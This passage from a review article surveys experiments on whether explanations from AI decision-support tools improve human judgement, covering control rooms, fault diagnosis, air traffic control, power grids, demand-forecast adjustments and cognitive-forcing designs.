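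But drivers rarely need to know what electronic stability control is doing when it stops a car from skidding. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that designers should decide how much to reveal by testing with people in realistic conditions. The accidents are a strong argument for telling people when a bad sensor may be driving an automatic action, but they don't show that pilots would have benefited from a constant account of everything the software was doing.

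Reviews of transparency experiments reach somewhat different conclusions. Skraaning and colleagues examined the evidence for the most influential design model, which the US military developed for people who supervise software agents. The model predicts that people will perform better when a display shows more about what an agent is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. Results for task performance and trust sometimes matched the model's predictions, but results were mostly weak for workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next).

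Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reported more positive results in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Across 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, agent transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness without adding workload when people supervised agents or responded to their proposals. But the effects varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display integrated the information. About half of the experiments were military and only one was nuclear, so the trend is mostly evidence about tasks such as supervising drones.

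By contrast, a report by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that transparent displays increased workload and that people became worse at multitasking and at monitoring the system. A control room operator who has to watch several screens during an alarm could have the same problem.

### A chemical plant simulator

An AI that helps operators act can also weaken their understanding of the plant. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, simulated the control room of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator had 80 alarms, plus some irrelevant ones. In one scenario, a tank's main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a backup that was slow to start, and meanwhile adjust the pump to slow the fall in pressure.

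One study compared on-screen procedures with an AI system that detected faults and recommended actions. The system used an influence diagram, a network of causes, probabilities and possible actions that people can inspect. The study reported that the AI system improved performance and reduced mental workload, but that operators' situation awareness may fall as they come to depend on its guidance.

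This comparison measures the effect of the whole system, so it can't isolate the readable model's contribution. It does show that readable models don't necessarily keep people alert. An operator can follow a good recommendation without reading the network behind it, and may then be slower to notice when the next one is wrong.

### Diagnosing faults in machines

Maintenance staff judge a machine's condition from its sensors, which is closer to forecasting than inspecting a circuit board is. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested whether reasons help with this. They gave 24 chemical engineering students, ten of whom had worked in industry, software that estimated the condition of a valve, a pump or a cooler in a hydraulic system. The possible answers were normal, minor malfunction and failure.

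Each student worked through 48 cases, all with sensor graphs and a table of probabilities. In a quarter of them, a bar chart also showed how much weight the software had given to each of five inputs. Another quarter came with if-then rules, another with both, and the last with neither. The software was wrong in eight cases because it had either used inputs it shouldn't have or weighted its inputs wrongly.

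This test should have favoured explanations, because the errors were in the inputs and weights that the explanations described. But the explanations didn't significantly change students' accuracy or how often they accepted right estimates and rejected wrong ones. Trust, workload, confidence and speed didn't change significantly either.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each student saw only two wrong estimates with each display, or 48 across the whole group. The odds of correctly rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.43 times as high with the bar chart as without any explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, which is consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The bar chart's benefit to overall accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), while the rules had almost no effect.

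The students may also have had little need for an explanation of the software's estimates, because the researchers had taught them to read the five sensors, look up the probabilities and calculate the most likely condition themselves. Someone who does this for every case can find a wrong estimate without knowing how the software reached it. An engineer responsible for hundreds of pumps has no time for that, and might gain more from a chart that shows which estimates to check.

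The errors were also somewhat artificial. The researchers set the weights by hand and counted an estimate as right if it followed the procedures of an imaginary company, so students were checking whether the software had applied the company's rules. A maintenance engineer wants to know whether the pump will break, and a model that doesn't follow those rules might still forecast that correctly.

A more recent experiment found that explanations helped. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) had 30 people diagnose anomalies with the help of an AI agent. Each person was randomly assigned an agent of high, medium or low accuracy and completed one session in which it explained its recommendations and one in which it didn't. With explanations, people performed better on measures based on the number of correct diagnoses and the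 time taken, and reported more trust, confidence and situation awareness.

The agent's accuracy affected people's performance, workload and confidence but had no significant effect on their trust, whereas explanations raised trust. This is worrying because a plant that relied on trust questionnaires might not notice that its diagnostic model had become worse. With about ten people per agent, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust.

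These two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. They used different tasks and explanations, and the Toronto study's confidence intervals don't rule out a benefit. Dutta and colleagues' performance measures also don't distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

### Air traffic controllers and safe routes

Air traffic controllers act on predictions of where aircraft will be in the next few minutes, so their work is closer to using forecasts than inspection is. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, studied 11 experts and ten students at a French aviation school. The experts averaged 15 years of operational experience, and the students were about to move to their first control centres.

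An algorithm searched for ways to keep aircraft apart and proposed the best one it had found, such as a left turn followed by a return to the original route. In one condition, controllers saw only the proposal. In the other, they also saw a heatmap of the alternatives the algorithm had explored. Green areas showed course changes that would keep the aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red areas showed those that would bring them closer than that. A controller who preferred a right turn could see at once whether it was safe.

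Recordings of brain activity indicated that both experts and students had a lower mental workload with the heatmap. The effect was statistically significant but very small, accounting for less than 2% of the variation. Controllers said they were more willing to use the system when it included the heatmap (*p* = 0.048), but they did not think the heatmap would make them significantly faster or more accurate.

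In interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap, but the experts ultimately favoured the bare proposal. They worried that the colours would clutter the radar display, hide important information and take up too much of their attention. Some controllers thought the heatmap was better suited to training and planning, where people have more time. Experts also pointed out that the algorithm left out some factors they consider, such as spreading delays fairly among flights.

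Cartocci and colleagues report how hard people worked and how they felt about the system, but not whether they chose safer or more efficient routes. Lower workload could mean that the heatmap made the proposal easier to check, or that controllers checked it less. To distinguish between these possibilities, an experiment would need to include some bad proposals and count how many the controllers caught.

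A heatmap like this could also be a useful form of explanation in industry. An operator facing a Kappa forecast of 34 could see a map of possible temperature changes, with green for those that should bring Kappa back into range. This would help the operator decide what to do as well as whether to worry. But the model would have to predict the effects of each change correctly, and the chemistry of wood is much harder to calculate than the geometry of flight paths.

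### Forecasts in a power grid control room

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, already uses AI advice based on forecasts in its control rooms. Its GridOptions tool deals with congestion, which occurs when power lines or transformers are about to carry more than they safely can. The tool uses forecasts for the next 24 hours to suggest ways to relieve the overload by switching connections in substations. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes it as the first tool of its kind in use in real control rooms.

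GridOptions gives the operator several strategies, with evidence for and against each, rather than a single answer to accept or reject. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators use it. They first check the hours in which the forecast shows congestion, and then which lines or transformers would be overloaded. Next they add the suggested strategies to a table and compare the overloads that would remain under each. Then they open a drawing of the substation to see which switches to operate. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching actions.

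All eight senior operators who used the tool took part in the evaluation. None of them failed any of the 11 small tasks in the control room, and four needed no help. Average trust was moderate, at 69 out of 100. Three operators then did some larger tasks, gave the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and rated their workload at zero.

These scores show that experienced operators could navigate the tool. The study can't show whether the tool's evidence for and against each strategy improved decisions, because no group used a version without it. The tests also included no cases in which the AI's suggestions were poor. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were much easier than managing a real overload, and the researchers had chosen two of the three operators because they had done so well in the first round. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that stress, or operators with less trust in AI,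 could change the results.

Later research at TenneT suggests that the same explanation won't suit every forecast. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud about their decisions. A day ahead, weather forecasts may point to congestion in different places, and operators have time to explore several possibilities and want to know which plans would work under more than one forecast. On the day itself, they prepare a series of steps to take if conditions get worse. When a line fails unexpectedly, they have little doubt about the problem and hardly any time, so they need one workable plan.

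Koster and colleagues used these findings to design new displays that let operators restrict the AI's search to one region or ask it to test one forecast's plan against another. Nobody has yet shown that these displays improve decisions. AI4REALNET, the European project that funded the work on GridOptions, has since defined 12 test scenarios and 62 measures for AI used in operating networks such as power grids and railways, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The measures cover trust, usability, workload and the AI's reliability.

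### Using explanations to improve a process

Engineers can also use explanations of thousands of past outputs to find what makes a process go wrong. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel did this for a manufacturer of high-power semiconductors, in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (2022). They trained a model to predict yield, the share of transistor chips that are usable, from production records. They then used Shapley values to see which production steps accounted for most of the variation in yield, and chose improvements to those steps.

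The researchers tested the improvements in a field experiment at the factory. Yield loss, the share of chips that were unusable, was 21.7% lower than the average in their data. For example, a yield loss of 10% would fall to about 7.8%.

The field experiment matters because Shapley values don't establish causes. Changing a production step and measuring the yield is a direct test of whether the change works. The manufacturer could try this on a limited number of chips, so a misleading explanation would have led to a failed trial. A pulp mill operator with a forecast of 34 can't test a correction this way, because any correction affects pulp that the mill is about to sell.

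The experiment didn't compare engineers who had Shapley values with engineers who chose improvements without them. It shows that explanations can lead to changes that work, but not how much better those changes were than the ones experienced engineers would have made anyway.

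## Evidence from demand and stock planning

Demand planners have adjusted computer forecasts for decades. Many companies keep the original forecast, the planner's version and the sales that followed, so researchers can measure how well people override forecasts in their ordinary work. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes the usual procedure in supply-chain companies. A computer system produces a forecast for each product, and planners then change some of these forecasts, ostensibly to allow for exceptional circumstances.

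### How companies score an adjustment

Forecast value added measures whether the planners' changes helped. In its simplest form,

forecast value added = average error of the system's forecast − average error of the planner's forecast

Each error counts as positive, whether the forecast was too high or too low. The table shows four weeks for one invented product.

| Week | System's forecast | Planner's forecast | Planner's reason | Actual sales | System's error | Planner's error |
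|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 130 | 160 | A promotion is running | 135 | 5 | 25 |
| **2** | 100 | 60 | A big customer is closed for stocktaking | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| **3** | 100 | 105 | The number looks low | 98 | 2 | 7 |
| **4** | 100 | 100 | No change | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | | | | | 13 | 11.75 |

The planner's changes reduced the average error by 1.25 units a week, about 10% of the system's error, but two of the three changes, those in weeks 1 and 3, made the forecasts less accurate. The system's forecast for week 1 already included the promotion, so the planner counted it twice. If the planner had changed only the forecast for week 2, the average error would have been 5.5 units. A useful explanation would prevent the changes in weeks 1 and 3 without discouraging the one in week 2.

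### What the records show

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias (the tendency to forecast too high or too low) for only just over half of the products. Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite an earlier version of the analysis in which the share of products with better accuracy ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another.

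Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones typically improved it, particularly when they were large. One likely reason is optimism, since a planner who hopes for strong sales needs little evidence to raise a forecast. A planner who cuts a forecast by half usually has a definite reason, such as a lost customer.

Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners effectively used relevant information the system lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting future sales. In a 2024 conference talk, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin gave the example of planners adjusting a forecast because the previous one had a large error. A single large error may be due to chance, in which case correcting for it the following month only adds a new error.

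These findings weaken the argument from private information, but they don't refute it. Planners may know useful things and still get the size of the change wrong, or make so many needless changes that the average hides the benefit of the good ones. Some adjustments are also made for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews research in which planners changed forecasts to show that they had done their job, or to satisfy colleagues. Explaining the model would not remove these motives.

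The pattern is similar with newer AI forecasts. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) covers 30 million forecasts for a large European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day in 2019. Planners made more large increases than large cuts to these forecasts, but the increases were often inaccurate, while the cuts were generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

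KLU, the researchers' university, reports in *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* that planners changed roughly 5% of the forecasts, or about 1.5 million, and improved only half of those. Like the planner in week 1, they tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the AI had already taken into account. But when they knew something the AI couldn't, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast rose above 70%.

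This is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe. An explanation that showed how much a discount had already added to the forecast ought to prevent it, but the retailer's records can't show whether it would, because they contain no comparison of planners with and without explanations.

Sales records may also make downward adjustments look more accurate than they were. Suppose customers want 90 units, but the planner has cut the forecast from 100 to 60 and the shop stocks only 60. It sells all 60, so the planner's forecast looks perfect and the system's looks 40 units too high. Unless the company estimates the sales it missed, the planner gets a better score for a cut that left the shop short of stock. An accuracy score also treats errors in both directions as equal, although upward and downward changes carry different risks, as *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*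 points out.

### When overrides raise profits

A field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops measured profit directly and was more favourable to human judgement. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, compared products stocked using only an algorithm's forecast with products for which merchants could override the forecast. Overrides raised profits by 4.92% on average.

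The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. In the web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by how much gross margin each had earned the year before. The top fifth accounted for about 97% of the net gain from overrides, while overrides slightly reduced profits for products between the 10th and 40th percentiles. Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products regardless of margin, so they could have skipped thousands of reviews with little loss of profit.

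Overrides also helped most with growing products, which have little history for an algorithm to learn from. They cut the average squared forecast error for these products from 5.98 to 2.35, on a scale adjusted for the number of shops. For established products, the error hardly changed (2.26 without overrides and 2.25 with them). Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, likewise treat uncertainty as one of two critical influences on forecast accuracy when people and AI work together. The other is how far ahead the forecast looks.

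Kesavan and colleagues also checked whether the merchants' changes contained real information. Leaving aside any constant bias, the calculation is

variance of the final error = variance of the algorithm's error + variance of the change + 2 × covariance of the two

The merchants' changes always add variance. They reduce the total variance only if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, which makes the covariance negative. In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 but the covariance term subtracted 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768. The merchants evidently knew something that the algorithm's forecasts did not reflect, perhaps news about particular products or a general sense of where the algorithm went wrong.

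The experiment doesn't contradict the retailer's records, because overrides can be worthless for most products and still produce a net benefit through a few important ones. The benefit also depends on the forecast that people start from. The merchants' advantage on growing products might shrink if that forecast came from a model pretrained on many other companies' product launches.

People may also treat a forecast differently when they know it comes from AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 field observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional model. The researchers think people expect more of AI and so react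 more strongly when its forecasts are poor. Planners also made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved. Some of the apparent need for explanations may therefore fade once a new system has performed well for a while.

### Showing planners the parts of a forecast

Feddersen tested whether people adjust a forecast more sensibly when they can see its components. The forecasts came from Prophet, a program that adds these components together. In one example, Prophet forecast sales of 70 units for Memorial Day. It started from a level of 72, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because the holiday falls on a Monday, then added 43.1 for the holiday itself.

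The participants were online workers in the United States, recruited because they had or wanted a job in management or sales. Each reviewed 14-day forecasts for three Walmart food products. One group saw only the forecast and past sales. Another also saw the forecast's components, and a third could edit them as well. Everyone could drag individual forecast values up or down.

Feddersen measured the size of the changes by adjustment volume, which is the total change someone made to the forecasts divided by the total change that would have made them perfect. If the model forecasts 100 and sales are 120, moving the forecast to either 110 or 90 gives a volume of 0.5.

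| | Forecast only | Components shown | Components shown and editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| **Forecasts changed** | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| **Average adjustment volume** | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| **Final error ÷ Prophet's error** | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| **Standard deviation of that ratio** | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| **Satisfaction score** | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

All three groups made Prophet's forecasts worse on average. People who saw the components adjusted the forecasts about a third less in total than people who saw only the forecast, and their results varied less. A company might value this consistency, because a few very bad changes can do more damage than many small ones. But the three groups' average errors did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing the components made the final forecasts more accurate.

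The version with editable components had the worst average error and the most erratic results. People using it left more forecasts unchanged, but those who made changes made the largest ones. Dragging the weekly effect for Monday changes every Monday in the forecast, so a small mouse movement can make the forecast much worse. Four of the five largest adjustments in the experiment came from this group, and nearly all of these changes were to components rather than to single days.

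People who saw only the forecast were the most satisfied, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the group that had editable components. They also rated their understanding of the model highest, although they had learned nothing about it. Feddersen calls this an "ignorance is bliss" attitude. Many people in the other two groups wrote that they could see the tool's value but wanted more time or instruction.

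The bonus encouraged unnecessary changes. Participants earned 20 cents for each percentage point by which they improved on Prophet, up to a dollar per product, and lost nothing if they made the forecast worse. Experienced online workers may also have preferred the version without components, because it took less time for the same pay. They would have been more likely to notice that they risked nothing by changing a forecast, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

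A more basic limitation is that participants had no private information, so leaving the forecast alone was usually best. They improved one product's forecast considerably, but that forecast was visibly too low on the chart. Feddersen had planned a harder test in which one product's Monday and Tuesday sales had recently shifted in a way the model did not account for, and an imaginary colleague gave bad advice about another product. That version could have shown whether the components helped people tell good reasons for changing a forecast from bad ones, but Feddersen dropped it because people in a trial run found the task overwhelming.

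### The readable model at Tapestry

A field experiment at the fashion company Tapestry found that employees could be more likely to override a model they understood. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied allocators, who decide how many units of each product to send to each shop. Half of the recommendations they received came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and half came from a machine-learning model that they couldn't follow.

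The allocators accepted more recommendations from the opaque model, and their decisions turned out better. When they overruled the readable model where the two models performed about equally well, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less, Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (MIT Sloan School of Management).

DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, including ten allocators, to find out why. They concluded that the readable model led to "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand a complex process better than they do. The allocators often made up stories linking the model's inputs to its output, then used these stories to overrule it.

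Suppose, for example, that a shop sold 12 handbags last week, six the week before and five the week before that. The model weights these weeks at 50%, 30% and 20%, which gives an average of 8.8, so it recommends sending nine. The allocator sees that the 12 raised the average most, remembers that last week was sunny, decides the sales were a fluke and sends six. The story may be right, but someone who can see the three figures can find a story for almost any week. The opaque model doesn't show how each week's sales affected its recommendation, so the allocator has no such figure to dispute.

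The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being able to read the model, because the two models also differed in other ways:

- The opaque model used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, while the readable one used only three weeks of sales. An allocator who knew about a coming promotion therefore had a good reason to correct the readable model.
- The opaque model was more complex, and people may have respected it for that reason.
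- Allocators knew that their colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing" and believe that it made people more willing to accept the recommendations.

Comparing the models where they performed about equally well partly solves the problem of the different data. It can't separate the effect of readability from that of the colleagues' involvement, and the researchers attribute the result to the two combined. A cleaner experiment would use one model, tell all the allocators the same thing about who built it, and explain its recommendations to a random half of them.

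Even so, Tapestry is a useful counterexample to the assumption that people defer more to models they understand. Its result differs from Feddersen's, plausibly because Tapestry's allocators knew their shops well and could find reasons to object to any input. Feddersen's participants knew nothing about the products beyond what was on the screen, so seeing the components gave them few new grounds for objection. Experience may therefore make an explanation both more useful and easier to misuse.

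### Helping people use what only they know

An experiment on private information offers the best evidence that a simple explanation can improve adjustments. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's forecasts to help them. The researchers suspected that people would follow a fixed habit, which they call naive advice weighting:

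final forecast = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's forecast

The weight *w* stays the same whether or not the person knows something the algorithm doesn't, so the person can rely on the algorithm too little in some cases and too much in others. Suppose a planner always uses a weight of one half, and the algorithm forecasts 100 units. If the planner has no private information but guesses 120 from the sales chart, the final forecast is 110, although 100 would probably be better. If the planner expects 160 because they know about a new order for 60 units that the algorithm has missed, the final forecast is only 130.

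The experiment confirmed the habit, which increased forecast errors by 20% to 61%. A second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues tested feature transparency, which means showing people what information the algorithm uses, even if its workings remain opaque. This reduced errors by 25% because it helped people judge when and how to depart from the algorithm. In a third experiment, encouraging people to change the forecast only on the basis of their private information reduced errors by 34%.

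A list of inputs is much simpler than a set of Shapley values, but it directly addresses the planner's problem. If the list includes promotions, the planner in week 1 should leave the forecast unchanged. If it doesn't include customers' closing dates, the planner in week 2 should lower the forecast. But the list can't show how much the promotion added to the forecast.

The result may be weaker in a real company, where people who know that the model lacks a piece of private information often can't tell how much that information is worth. Feddersen describes a 2011 experiment by Goodwin and others in which people kept acting on rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time and gave no indication of how large a change to make.

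Some methods change the question planners answer instead of explaining the model. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking planners how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast to account for information the algorithm doesn't use. In the example, the planner would answer zero without the new order and 60 with it. The researchers prove that, because people make random errors, this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast. Planners who give a complete forecast also have to judge the trend and the season again, and they make new mistakes when they do.

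Companies can also correct planners' forecasts afterwards. If a planner's forecasts have been 10% too high on average, software can scale down the next one. Fildes and colleagues found that a similar debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, let an algorithm learn how much weight to give human judgement. Their method was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast freely.

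Another approach is to show people how well similar adjustments have worked. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, studied supervisors who had to choose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision of it. Supervisors who saw only the overall probability that a revision would help were too optimistic about revisions. They used the guidance more when it gave separate probabilities for different directions and sizes of change, provided those probabilities differed clearly. A supervisor who knows that large increases usually fail to improve the forecast can be sceptical of the next one without understanding the model.

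### Whether explanations stop only the bad adjustments

An explanation can reduce harmful adjustments by making people change forecasts less in general, or by helping them choose which forecasts to change. In the four-week example, if an explanation made the planner shrink every change by a third, roughly the reduction Feddersen found, the average error would fall from 11.75 units to about 9.7. But the error in week 2, when the planner had a good reason for the change, would rise from 5 to about 8. If the explanation instead stopped the changes in weeks 1 and 3 and left week 2 alone, the average error would fall to 5.5.

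Feddersen's experiment shows that displaying the components of a forecast can make people more restrained in changing it, but it couldn't show whether they would still make justified changes. By contrast, the Tapestry experiment suggests that a readable model can lead experienced staff to make more bad overrides. Only Balakrishnan and colleagues tested people with private information and found that an explanation helped them decide when to use that information. The explanation described the model's inputs rather than its reasons for a particular forecast.

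The distinction matters most for products like the growing ones at the spare-parts chain, where merchants' overrides greatly improved the forecasts. An explanation that persuaded merchants to accept more of the algorithm's numbers could have cost the chain money on those products, while saving it a little on the low-margin products whose numbers merchants had no good reason to change.

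## Conditions under which explanations help

Heatmaps made Siemens workers much better at judging circuit boards, but heatmaps on chest X-rays barely helped clinicians avoid being misled by a biased model. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer with less effort than working it out alone. This theory could account for such differences.

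### Whether the person can check the answer

The main example is a maze. If a model reports only that a large maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the model's answer but can't refute it, because the maze may have another way out even if the drawn path crosses a wall.

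Whether a person can use an explanation to check an answer also depends on the question. For example, the path to one of three exits doesn't show which exit is nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would. Similarly, an operator who is advised to cook the pulp longer can judge that advice more easily if the screen also shows the model's predictions for the alternatives.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. It did in five, and in each of these people and the model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, people and the model together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three, they did do better together, but they also did so when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which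 explanations allowed verification.

Until the outcome is known, an operator can check a forecast only by looking at what went into it and what happened in similar cases.

| What the screen shows | What the operator can check now | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Digester temperature raised the Kappa forecast most | Whether a second thermometer agrees | Whether the model gives temperature the right weight |
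| The model assumes pine | Whether the mill is cooking pine | How well the model predicts this batch |
| A similar case from March | Whether the wood and production rate match, and what Kappa was | Whether today will turn out the same way |
| A forecast Kappa of 34 | Nothing until the pulp is ready | Whether Kappa will be 34 |

These checks can expose some bad forecasts but can't confirm a good one. Fok and Weld describe two ways the checks fail. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as when every sensor works and Kappa still comes out at 30. It can also be right for a bad reason, so an operator who finds a faulty input may reject a sound forecast.

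They also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. For example, if a model shows a valid path through a maze, the path proves that the maze has a way out, however the model found it. This argument doesn't carry over well to forecasts, because an operator with a broken thermometer needs to know whether the forecast really depends on that thermometer's readings.

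Some studies of language models suggest that people are more careful when they look at the underlying evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of this evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more, though sceptical people may simply have been more inclined to look at the evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people over-relied less when answers cited sources. In a plant, the source could be a link from each stated reason to the sensor trend behind it.

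### When people bother to check

People who can check an answer may not think it worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

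On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced this over-reliance. These mazes take a lot of work to solve alone, so tracing the path saved much more effort than it did on a small maze.

The format of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), people over-relied on it as much as they did without an explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version. In another study, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

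These results suggest that plants should use explanations where checking a forecast unaided takes a long time, and should make likely faults obvious. For example, software that compares duplicate thermometers could mark the one that disagrees, so that the operator doesn't have to find it among 40 trends. But in the maze task, the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible error, and Vasconcelos and colleagues don't know whether their results extend to tasks with uncertain outcomes or higher stakes.

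An experiment with a more realistic display gives reason for caution. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time. For half of the missions, the screen also showed how the software had calculated its scores. For example, if the software had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

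With the calculation on screen, students accepted more of the right advice and decided faster, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. They could notice the errors only by comparing the chart with the map, and they had at most 25 seconds to decide. So an explanation doesn't help people reject wrong advice just because they could check it in principle.

### Judging before seeing the forecast

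A plant can also try to make people think before they see the forecast. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), it originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes the best-known test with AI. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds.

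| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Suggestion and explanation delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Found it when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong choice** | – | 64% | 48% |

The delay helped people resist wrong suggestions, although they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. It made no difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, people who had to wait or ask did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72%).

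People rated the delayed versions as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A plant that let its staff vote on the display might therefore choose the one that protects them least against the AI's errors.

A 30-second wait hardly matters for a digester that takes hours to respond, but a demand planner who waits that long for each of 300 products would lose two and a half hours. The planner could limit first judgements to the few products where errors are expensive.

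Later experiments also found a trade-off or no benefit. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time gave its advice either immediately or only in certain cases, such as when the person asked for it or had already disagreed with it. Holding back the advice could reduce over-reliance, but people then also rejected more correct advice, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

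Another option is to keep the person's and the AI's judgements separate throughout. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it was also more accurate in almost all the cases where the AI explained its advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compares the same procedure with a majority vote among people, on tasks that include geopolitical forecasting. The procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

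Whether this procedure suits a plant depends partly on how accurate its engineers are. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time about whether a machine will fail, and the model's and engineers' errors are all independent. With two engineers who are each right 85% of the time, the procedure is right in 95% of cases. If the engineers are each right only 70% of the time, it is right in 87%, and the plant would do better to follow the model alone. The procedure also requires a second qualified person, who may not be available on a night shift.

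### Learning from outcomes

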